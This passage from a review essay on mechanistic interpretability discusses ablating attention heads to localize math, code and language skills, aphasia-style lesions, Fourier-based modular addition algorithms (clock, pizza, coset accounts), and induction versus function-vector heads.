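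They conclude that larger models localize skills more strongly, because removing five heads generally lowers a larger model's score by more points. But smaller models have fewer points to lose. As a share of the intact score, the average loss on GSM8K falls with size in the Llama models, from 69% with 1 billion weights to 62% with 3 billion and 52% with 8 billion. In Qwen2.5, Alibaba's model family, it is 50% at 3 billion, 73% at 7 billion and 51% at 14 billion. The effect on plain arithmetic changes more clearly with size. Removing the GSM8K heads lowered the arithmetic score from 51.7% to 49.7% in the smallest Llama model and from 85.3% to 25.1% in the largest, as one would expect if the heads serve mathematics in general rather than one test.

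The effect of removing code heads depends more on a model's family than on its size. Removing five of them lowered MBPP scores by 20% to 23% in the three Llama models and by 91% to 100% in the three Qwen models. The Qwen losses might partly reflect a failure to produce code in the format the test expects. Even so, whether programming is a localized skill seems to depend on the model.

### Do mathematics and code come apart?

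Showing a double dissociation between mathematics and code requires measuring how removing each set of heads affects each skill. Bair and colleagues report how removing the mathematics heads affects mathematics and how removing the code heads affects code. They also say that removing the mathematics heads leaves other tasks relatively unaffected, but their detailed results include no figures for how removing the mathematics heads affects code or how removing the code heads affects mathematics.

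The general tests have the model choose between given answers, whereas GSM8K requires a worked solution, so a lesion that disrupted long answers would look like a loss of mathematics. The same lesion lowered the score on plain arithmetic by 60.2 points, which counts against this explanation because Bair and colleagues also score that test by comparing given answers. Code would still be a better comparison than the general tests, because it too requires a long answer.

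The results include one complete crossover, in Llama-3.2-3B. It involves the mathematics heads and a single first-layer head required for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Five mathematics heads removed | 24.8 | 59.2 |
| One first-layer head removed | 64.4 | 23.7 |

Each damaged model beats the other on one test by a wide margin, so the pair passes Shallice's test and the dissociation is real. But this doesn't show that the model keeps mathematics and knowledge in different places. Removing the first-layer head had no effect on ARC Challenge, another multiple-choice test, which covers school science. Bair and colleagues suspect that the head handles the format of the questions. The usual scoring software scores the letter the model picks on MMLU but compares the wording of the answers on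 ARC, so the lesion may have removed the ability to pick a letter.

The same head also accounts for most of this model's score on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1-8B has no such head. Removing the five heads chosen for each subject lowered its score by 0.5 points in biology, 3.2 in chemistry and 2.6 in cybersecurity. Bair and colleagues suggest that heads for specific hazardous subjects may emerge only in larger models, but such small losses are weak evidence for this.

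*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports cross-tests for neurons. For each of 46 tasks covering language and formal, physical and social reasoning, researchers removed the neurons that mattered most from six models. Removing language neurons lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in the other domains by less than 0.5%. The damaged models made grammatical errors but still mostly reasoned correctly. After the researchers removed neurons for physical reasoning, the models reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. This looks like a double dissociation between language and physical reasoning, although the evidence that grammar stayed intact comes from reading the outputs rather than from a score.

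One ability can depend on another even when the two use mostly different attention heads. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the heads needed to name an object in a picture overlap little with those needed to locate it. Yet removing the naming heads badly damaged the model's ability to locate objects, probably because it has to identify an object before it can locate it.

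### Heads that almost every task needs

The search found some of the same heads for every skill. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads, and found them in the first two layers of all three Llama models. Removing one of them, head 29 of layer 1 (counting from zero), from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on the general tests. Without this head, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K, and it answered every MBPP question with a function that checks whether a number is prime.

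"Universal" is a slight exaggeration. The same removal left swearing and rhyming intact. Removing head 31 of the same layer also destroyed the model's mathematical ability but lowered MMLU by only 0.2 points. Bair and colleagues suggest that universal heads support coherent language generation, but a model that can still rhyme has kept some of that ability.

Bair and colleagues left universal heads out of the lists for particular skills, which makes it less surprising that the remaining heads are specific. They stress that their method doesn't look for heads that affect only one skill. This is true of the regression, but the filter they apply afterwards removes the least specific heads.

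### Does the attention architecture concentrate skills?

The difference between Llama and Qwen on code shows that a skill can be compact in one model and diffuse in another. Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that this depends largely on how a model's heads share information.

An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position it reads, then applies the resulting weights to the value vectors from those positions. In standard multi-head attention, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several heads share keys and values, though each head still has its own queries. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and four sets of keys and values in each layer, so seven heads share each set.

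Venkatesh compared Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention, with Pythia, an older model family that uses standard attention. The tasks were the "Mary and John" sentences, induction on random tokens, and simple facts such as the capital of France. The table gives the number of removals needed to cause 80% of the possible damage. For each family, the test included only facts that all three of its models knew.

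| Model | Names | Induction | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | no measurable skill | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Qwen2.5 models take fewer removals than Pythia models on every task, and model size explains little of the difference. But each removal silences one head in Pythia, while in Qwen2.5 it silences all six or seven heads that share the same keys and values. The six removals for induction in Qwen2.5-1.5B could therefore affect up to 36 of the model's 336 heads, or 11%, while the 22 removals in Pythia-1.4B affect 6%. By this count, induction may be more concentrated in Pythia. Facts still involve fewer heads in Qwen2.5 after this correction, at six compared with 50 in Pythia. Some of the figures are also unstable. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 removals on the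 shared facts but only four on the larger set of facts that it knew. For facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Venkatesh gives one removal in the table of results and eight in the text.

Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data and training methods, and that only matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention could isolate its effect. The results on code give reason to doubt that grouped-query attention explains the difference, because Llama and Qwen both use it and their results differ greatly. Bair and colleagues, however, sometimes found several of a skill's heads in one group, which fits the idea that a skill depends on shared keys and values. Removing individual heads can also be enough to disable an ability in a model with grouped-query attention. According to *HydraHead* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B can no longer find a fact hidden in a long text when about 1%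 of its heads, scattered over many layers, are removed.

A more basic problem is that Venkatesh did not test the damaged models on unrelated tasks. Removing a randomly chosen head from the middle layers did no harm on the names task, which shows that the location of the damage matters, but not that the important heads are specific to names or facts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the most important head for facts and the five most important for names all belong to the same group of seven heads in layer 0. Bair and colleagues also identified that fact head as a mathematics head in the same model.

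We can reasonably infer that this group does early processing that most tasks depend on, as Llama's universal heads do, though neither study tested this. If so, Venkatesh found a bottleneck for the whole model rather than a compact circuit for each skill. However, when Bair and colleagues removed the shared head together with the four other mathematics heads, the model's MMLU score fell by only 1.1 points. If the group is universal, its other members can apparently compensate for one missing head.

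### Lesions modelled on aphasia

A finer test, suggested by patients with Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia, is whether a lesion can damage a model's grammar but spare its meaning, or the reverse. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers searched for such lesions in 11 models. They had each model tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. A classifier, trained mostly on transcripts of patients and healthy speakers, judged which type of aphasia the answer resembled. The researchers removed attention heads until the classifier gave the intended type a probability above one half, then put back as many as they could without losing that result. This worked in 54 of 66 attempts, and one of the lesions contained 101 heads.

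The two types of lesion overlapped heavily. For the same model and task, a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion were also in the other, and the total overlap was three times that expected by chance. Removing heads that made an answer more Broca-like usually made it more Wernicke-like too. On new prompts, the damaged models were worse at language but showed the intended type of impairment in only one of 184 answers. The researchers describe these sets of heads as circuits for distinct language functions, which seems too strong for a set whose removal produces Broca-like speech only in the answer used to find it.

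Steering separated the types of aphasia better than lesions did. The researchers took the average difference between a model's activations on patients' transcripts and on healthy speakers' transcripts, and added this direction to the activations of an intact model. Steering produced the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, while lesions in the same models produced it in one of 139. The Broca and Wernicke directions were nearly parallel, but each had a small component of its own, and adding only the component unique to the Wernicke direction was enough for the classifier to recognise Wernicke's aphasia. The difference between the types may therefore be localized in a subspace but not in particular components, though the directions may only be control points.

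One might expect better separation in a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each MLP layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared such a model, OLMoE, with OLMo, a dense model, in which every token uses the whole MLP layer. They trained copies of each model on transcripts from the two groups of patients to find the units that contributed most to imitating each group, then replaced the weights of up to 2% of those units with random values.

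In OLMo, the dense model, the Broca and Wernicke lesions led to similarly low scores on a text version of a clinical aphasia test. In OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model, the Wernicke lesions did more harm. This difference is only in severity on one overall score, so it can't establish a double dissociation. The units associated with each type of aphasia are better evidence. In OLMoE, the two sets of units mattered for different grammatical constructions, whereas in OLMo they had similar, diffuse profiles. The comparison between the models is still uneven, because a unit in OLMoE is an expert, which is a whole small network, while a unit in OLMo is a single hidden dimension or a small group of them.

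In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged one weight matrix in one layer at a time, without aiming for a particular type of aphasia. They did this in five models with about a billion weights each and had another language model check the outputs for symptoms. Damage to attention disproportionately affected fluency and the form of words, while damage to MLP layers made answers vaguer, more formulaic and more often irrelevant. These differences were consistent across models but small. After MLP damage, no symptom was more than about two percentage points more common than average. Damage to early layers mainly caused problems with grammar and meaning, and damage to the last 30% of the layers had almost no effect.

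These patterns don't match the human ones. In a subset that speech specialists labelled, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of 255 model samples did. Roll and colleagues conclude that these syndromes reflect the organisation of the human brain more than they reflect anything inherent in language.

Removing parts of a model might also separate understanding language from producing it. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested this by removing one head or layer at a time and comparing the damage to each ability. The experiment doesn't settle the question, because the researchers withdrew two of their statistics. One had no fixed scale, and the other reflected a term that both scores share.

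### Why damage is not function

The effect of removing a part can differ from what the part normally does, as the backup heads in the "Mary and John" circuit showed. In the intact circuit, some heads detect that "John" has already occurred. Inhibition heads use this to turn the name movers' attention away from "John", so they copy "Mary". When the name movers are removed, the backup heads do the copying instead, which researchers call self-repair. The measured effect of removing a part is therefore what it contributed minus whatever the rest of the model makes up for.

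Larger models may have more components that can substitute for a removed one. Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms after removing a component from a single layer of a model with 7 billion weights, although similar removals had clear effects in models with 1 billion. Symptoms appeared in the larger model when they damaged several layers at once.

Lesions can also reverse a model's preference. When Venkatesh removed the most important group of heads from Qwen2.5-1.5B, its preference for the right name went from 1.37 to −1.03, so it now preferred the wrong one. If the model had only lost track of the names, its preference should have ended up near zero. Perhaps other heads were still favoring the wrong name, or later layers were receiving input unlike anything in training.

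Replacing outputs with zero could cause the same problem, but it seems to have mattered little in these studies. When Bair and colleagues removed the mathematics heads from Llama-3.1-8B, its GSM8K score fell by 40.6 points if they replaced the heads' outputs with zero and by 36.3 if they used the average, a difference within the variation between runs. Roll and colleagues also got similar results when they replaced weights with their average. These results apply only to those particular lesions, since replacing outputs with zero did prove too noisy for the "Mary and John" circuit.

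Removing part of a model sometimes makes it better at a task. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, removed each head in turn from three models, picked the ten whose removal helped most on a given task, and tried removing every combination of up to three of them. On new problems, removing the best combination raised accuracy in all 12 pairs of model and task. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where the accuracy of SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. Most gains were much smaller, and some, such as solving eight more programming problems out of 500, could be due to chance.

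Training can leave a harmful head in place when the head also helps with another task. Nguyen and colleagues study a small attention model trained on two tasks that share an input, $U$, which is always $1$ or $-1$. Task A requires the model to ignore $U$, and task B requires it to add $aU$ to its answer. If the model must treat $U$ the same way in both tasks, its best compromise is to add $\tfrac{a}{2}U$, which gives a squared error of $a^2/4$ on each. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training can concentrate this compromise in one head. Removing that head reduces the error on task A to zero and raises the error on task B to $a^2$. A researcher would therefore call the head harmful after testing only task A, or call it the head for task B after testing only task B. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that this explains the gains from removing heads in real language models.

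## Why could modular addition and induction be explained so fully?

Researchers have worked out almost step by step how networks perform modular addition and induction. Removing part of a network rarely shows what that part was computing in such detail. The two skills also help test whether localization predicts how hard a capability is to interpret, because induction depends mainly on a few attention heads, while the best-studied network for modular addition uses most of its neurons.

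### Addition as rotation

In modular addition, numbers wrap round to 0 on reaching a fixed modulus, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 = 1, because 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but failed on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it rather suddenly began to get nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

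According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network adds $a$ and $b$ in four steps:

1. It turns each number into angles. If the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ stand at equal distances around a circle, $a$ has the angle $2\pi a/p$. At frequency $k$ the angle is $k$ times as large, or $w_k a$ with $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. The network looks up $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ in its embedding, a table with one vector for each token, and does the same for $b$.
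2. It computes the cosine and sine of the summed angle, $w_k(a+b)$, from these values. The cosine, for example, is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines.
3. It compares this angle with the angle of every possible answer $c$, using $\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$.
4. It adds up the results for a few frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

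The second step is the hard one because it multiplies one input by another, which a matrix of fixed weights can't do. An attention head can, because it multiplies attention weights by values, and here both vary with the inputs as waves. Nanda and colleagues found two heads that do this and two that mainly amplify the embeddings. The third step is easier because $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ don't depend on the input and can be stored as weights.

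Ignoring the weight that the network gives to each frequency, the score of answer $c$ is

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. These are the scores for 3 + 5 modulo 7:

| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
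| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Frequency 1 is enough to get the right answer, but the wrong answers 0 and 2 score almost as high. Adding frequency 2 raises the right answer's score to 2 and lowers theirs to 0.40. With frequency 3 as well, the right answer would score 3 and every wrong answer −0.5.

A larger modulus makes extra frequencies more important. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a single circle imprecise because the neighbours of the right answer also score highly. Modulo 113, they would score 0.998. A higher frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers instead. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of the 113 that makes a full turn. Adding frequency 35 rules that answer out,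 because it scores −0.990 there. But an answer wrong by 16 scores at least 0.96 at both frequencies, so the network needs a third. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

### Testing the explanation

The first clue came from a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embedding and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies were substantially present. The rest of the network used five of those six.

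They then checked the later steps against the weights. The weights leading from the neurons to the output scores almost reduce to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the predicted wave in $a+b$ accounts for 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the scores, over all 1.4 million combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$.

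Good fits could still miss what the network uses, so they also intervened. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing everything else from the scores lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activity halved the loss. Deleting only those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability. They also replaced the activity of 433 neurons with simple formulas that each use one frequency, which raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

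Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to study training, by measuring how well the network would do at each stage if it used only the five frequencies. This measure began to improve thousands of steps before performance on unseen pairs did, so the network was building the general method while it still relied on memorised answers. Performance on unseen pairs improved suddenly when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorised.

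Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies, though the frequencies differed. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the "Mary and John" circuit, where removing some combinations of heads exposed large gaps. But 79 of the 512 neurons did not fit a single frequency well, and later work has disputed the second step.

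### Many neurons, few frequencies

The skill is spread across many neurons. The 433 well-fitted neurons fall into five groups, one for each frequency, and the group for frequency 14 has 44 members. Removing neurons one at a time would probably do little damage, since so many share each frequency. But the skill occupies only ten directions in the 512-dimensional space of neuron activity. It has subspace localization without component localization, like the variable spread over a thousand neurons in the earlier example.

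Nanda and colleagues suspect that the method requires computation to be spread across many neurons. Networks trained with weight decay learned it, and so did some trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Networks trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never generalised. They speculate that this penalty favours solutions with few active neurons, which can't represent the waves. The failed runs don't establish that explanation, but they also don't support the idea that a skill must use few neurons to be understandable.

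Researchers could understand the skill because they found the right basis, the set of directions they use as coordinates. The best evidence comes from modular multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that earlier researchers had used the wrong waves as their basis when studying networks trained to multiply. They had found every frequency, with no small set standing out, which suggested a more diffuse and less interpretable method than the one for addition.

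Modulo a prime, every non-zero number is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from exponent 0 to 5 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up the number with exponent 5. That number is 5, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. If a network works this way, its waves look like noise when the numbers are in their usual order, and look clean only if the researcher sorts the numbers by exponent.

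Nguyen trained a network of the same design as Nanda and colleagues' to multiply modulo 113, and analysed it in both orders.

| | Usual order | Sorted by exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's frequencies | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Frequencies that stand out | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The columns in the table describe the same network. A researcher who measured concentration in the usual order would call the skill thoroughly distributed and would be wrong about how hard it is to explain. Nguyen's evidence comes from patterns in weights and activations, without the ablations that support the account of addition. About 80% of networks trained from different starting weights showed the pattern. Still, the contrast in the table is too large to be due to chance.

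### Clocks and pizzas

Not every network that adds does so by the same route. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named Nanda and colleagues' method the clock and described another, the pizza. In a pizza network, the two numbers again become points on a circle, but the network averages the points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and its direction from the centre gives half of $a+b$, up to a half-turn. At frequency $k$, the score becomes

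$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor shrinks all the scores when $a$ and $b$ are far apart on the circle. For 3 + 5 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the first factor is 0.62, so the right answer scores 0.62 instead of 1. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the network can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

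The pizza network had fixed attention weights, so its attention heads could not multiply one input by another. The pizza method needs only an absolute value, which MLP neurons can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues compared this network with one that had ordinary attention. For each network, they measured how much the right answer's score varied among input pairs with the same difference $a-b$, and divided that by how much it varied over all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the other, which they classified as using the clock method. They also found networks that used neither method.

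These variants show that a good fit can mislead. After Zhong and colleagues had isolated one circle in the pizza network, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the scores, while the pizza formula explained over 99%. Someone who knew only the clock formula might have accepted it as a rough account. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) makes the same point with artificial data, in which each formula explains 81% of the variance in scores generated by the other.

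Whether the clock exists at all is now in dispute. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained hundreds of networks with fixed and with learnable attention and found almost the same structure in both. Before the MLP applies its nonlinear function, a typical neuron receives the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$, with the same frequency and phase:

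$$\cos(w_k a + \phi) + \cos(w_k b + \phi).$$

This contains no product of the two inputs. Together, the neurons at one frequency represent the points of a filled disc, as in the pizza, rather than points on its rim. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the same disc in the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

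*Grokking Can Be Steered* slightly complicates this conclusion, because it reports clock-like ratios of 0.976 to 0.990 on Zhong and colleagues' scale under every learning rule it tests. But the ratio describes a network's outputs, and the dispute is about the inputs to its neurons.

Both sides agree that the network turns numbers into angles, uses a limited set of frequencies and scores answers by cosines of $a+b-c$. They disagree about how it multiplies, which is the second of the four steps Nanda and colleagues described. Researchers were still revising the explanation of that step two years later, even though the network is one of the simplest anyone has studied.

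### One algorithm for every group?

Addition modulo $p$ is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them that satisfies a few conditions. The ways of rearranging five objects form another group, with 120 elements, in which combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use one algorithm for all finite groups. The network replaces each element $a$ with a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining elements, and scores answer $c$ by

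$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right),$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries and $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$. The score is highest when $c$ is the result of combining $a$ and $b$. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the score is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the earlier algorithm is a special case.

In a network trained on the rearrangements of five objects, Chughtai and colleagues explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores with just two kinds of matrix. Removing the rest did not change the loss. The matrices a network used varied with its random starting weights, so the researchers concluded that a general principle holds across networks but the details of any one network are partly arbitrary.

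Dashiell Stander and colleagues then analysed networks trained on rearrangements in the same way and reached a different conclusion. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025), Stander's team found circuits based on cosets, which are classes of elements that share some property. For example, all the rearrangements that move the first object to third place form a coset, and so do all the numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 7.

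McCracken and colleagues try to reconcile these accounts, at least for modular addition, using a more abstract algorithm. The Chinese Remainder Theorem says that a number modulo 91 is determined by its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Some of a network's neurons could detect the first remainder and others the second, and the network could then find the one answer that matches both. A prime modulus can't be divided up this way, but a neuron tuned to one frequency still responds to a set of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers until, together, they leave only one.

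This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it picks $m$ frequencies at random. McCracken and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats every other by more than a fraction $\delta$ of its own score if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1},$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For a 90% chance of a lead of at least a tenth, a modulus of 113 requires six frequencies, and a modulus a hundred times as large requires only nine. The number of frequencies in their trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs alike.

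The prediction succeeded, but part of the agreement comes from describing the networks less precisely. Clocks and pizzas count as the same algorithm if the description leaves open how each step works. Predicting which pairs a damaged network would get wrong still requires knowing which of the two it used.

### How noisy neurons give a clean answer

A further gap was how single neurons, each tuned to one frequency, combine to give a reliable answer. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, answered this for a network with one hidden layer. Each of its neurons has a frequency $k$ and a phase $\phi$, which says where its wave begins. If the neurons square their inputs, one neuron's contribution to the score of answer $c$ is proportional to

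$$\cos^2\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\Big[\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) + 2\cos(w_k c + 2\phi) + \cos(w_k(a+b+c) + 4\phi)\Big].$$

Only the first term in the brackets, the signal, favours the right answer. The other two are noise, and the second can be twice as large as the signal. Unlike the signal, the noise depends on the neuron's phase. Suppose four neurons with the same frequency have phases of 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. Doubling the phases gives four directions evenly spaced around the circle, so the second terms add up to zero. Multiplying the phases by four gives directions that alternate between 0° and 180°, so the third terms cancel too. The signals add up because they all have the same sign.

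The factor in front of the brackets, which resembles the one in the pizza method, still introduces errors into the scores. If the network uses every frequency equally, the sum has the correct peak at $a+b$ and false peaks at $2a$ and $2b$. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the right answer, 1, gets a relative score of 2.5. The false peaks, 6 and 3, get 0.75 each, and all other answers get −1. The network answers correctly because the true peak is higher, and larger weights widen the gap.

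He and colleagues proved this for an idealised network whose neurons square their inputs, whereas the neurons in their main experiments set negative inputs to zero. They argue that the difference matters little, because only the part of a neuron's function that treats positive and negative inputs alike contributes to the answer. They tested this by changing the function after training. The networks still got every sum right when the neurons squared their input or took its absolute value, but accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly chance for a modulus of 23, when the neurons cubed their input or passed it on unchanged.

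One short formula describes what all the neurons in the modular addition network do, even though no single neuron gives a dependable answer and the network works because it has many neurons with different phases. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that a skill is hard to explain because many neurons share it.

### Induction in three steps

Induction is much more compact. If a text contains "Petra Novak" and later "Petra" again, a model with this skill predicts "Novak". More generally, after a sequence A B … A it predicts B, even if A and B are random tokens that it has never seen together before. To simplify, suppose that each name is one token. Two kinds of attention head then do the work:

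1. At the position of "Novak", a previous-token head attends to the token before it and writes into the residual stream that this token was "Petra".
2. At the second "Petra", an induction head looks for a position whose preceding token was "Petra". The note left by the first head matches, so the induction head attends to "Novak".
3. The induction head copies "Novak" to the output as its prediction for the next token.

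The induction head reads the previous-token head's output, so it has to be in a later layer. For example, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) identifies a previous-token head in layer 3 of Pythia-1B and an induction head in layer 4.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads in 2021, and Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied them in more depth in 2022. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) summarises the 2022 study's evidence from small models with one to three layers of attention and no MLPs. Induction heads appeared during training at about the same time as the models became better at in-context learning, which is learning from the prompt without any change to the weights. Removing the heads made the models worse at it. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a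 text with its loss on the 50th, because a model that learns from what it reads should predict later tokens better.

Random sequences give a cleaner test of the mechanism because the model can't rely on grammar or memorised phrases. Yin and Steinhardt repeat a sequence of 50 random tokens and measure how strongly each head attends from a repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence.

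Xu tested whether high-scoring heads are also necessary. When he removed four heads from a model with 51 million weights, trained to recall a code word from earlier in the text, its accuracy fell from about 96% to 20%. Removing four others from the same layer made no difference. When he retrained the model from different starting weights, it used different heads each time. In three models with about a billion active weights, between two and eleven heads accounted for almost all of the measured induction effect. But even when intact, these models scored only 1% to 5% on his test, which hid a single pair of random tokens in a long random sequence. The result is therefore weak evidence about how redundant induction is on easier inputs.

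Venkatesh, whose removal counts showed a similar contrast, finds that the number of high-scoring induction heads grows with model size in Pythia, while Qwen2.5 has fewer dominant ones. Having more of these heads does not necessarily make induction harder to explain. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) traces the twelve strongest induction heads in one model with 3 billion weights back through training. The researchers had built this model from a four-layer version by repeatedly copying layers, and the twelve heads descended from only four heads in that version. Most were further-trained copies of heads that already performed induction, so the same explanation could cover many of them.

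### How much of in-context learning is induction?

Many researchers once regarded induction heads as the main mechanism of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt tested this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task shared by the examples in a prompt. If the examples pair countries with their capitals, these heads produce a vector that stands for something like "give the capital". Adding the vector to the activations can make a model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

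To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's ten examples so the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over unshuffled prompts for the same task. If the right answer became more likely, the head carried information about the task. The top 2% of heads by this measure barely overlapped with the top 2% by induction score, and in seven of the 12 models they did not overlap at all.

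The two scores are still correlated, which had misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, the models' accuracy at learning tasks from ten examples fell more than when they removed random heads. But some of those induction heads also scored highly as function-vector heads. When they kept these and removed other induction heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion weights fell about as much as it did with random removals. Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still reduced accuracy substantially. The difference between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

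Researchers had used "in-context learning" for two different abilities. Induction heads help a model make use of a long text, and function-vector heads help it learn a task from examples. The earlier evidence measured the first ability. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected the difference between early and late tokens more than removing function-vector heads did, though this gap shrank in larger models.

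Function-vector heads may develop from induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads had first behaved as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector heads turn into induction heads. They suggest that learning induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. This explanation fits less well with the finding that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores harms performance.

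Induction may also come in more abstract forms. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identifies heads that copy whole multi-token concepts instead of one token at a time. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that perform induction over abstract variables, and suggests that their outputs are function vectors. If so, learning from examples might be a generalised version of the three steps above. For now, researchers can find function-vector heads and steer a model with their output, but they have a less exact account of how the heads identify the task. This is a problem for the localization proposal, because learning from examples is localized enough that removing a small share of heads disrupts it.

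### What the two skills have in common

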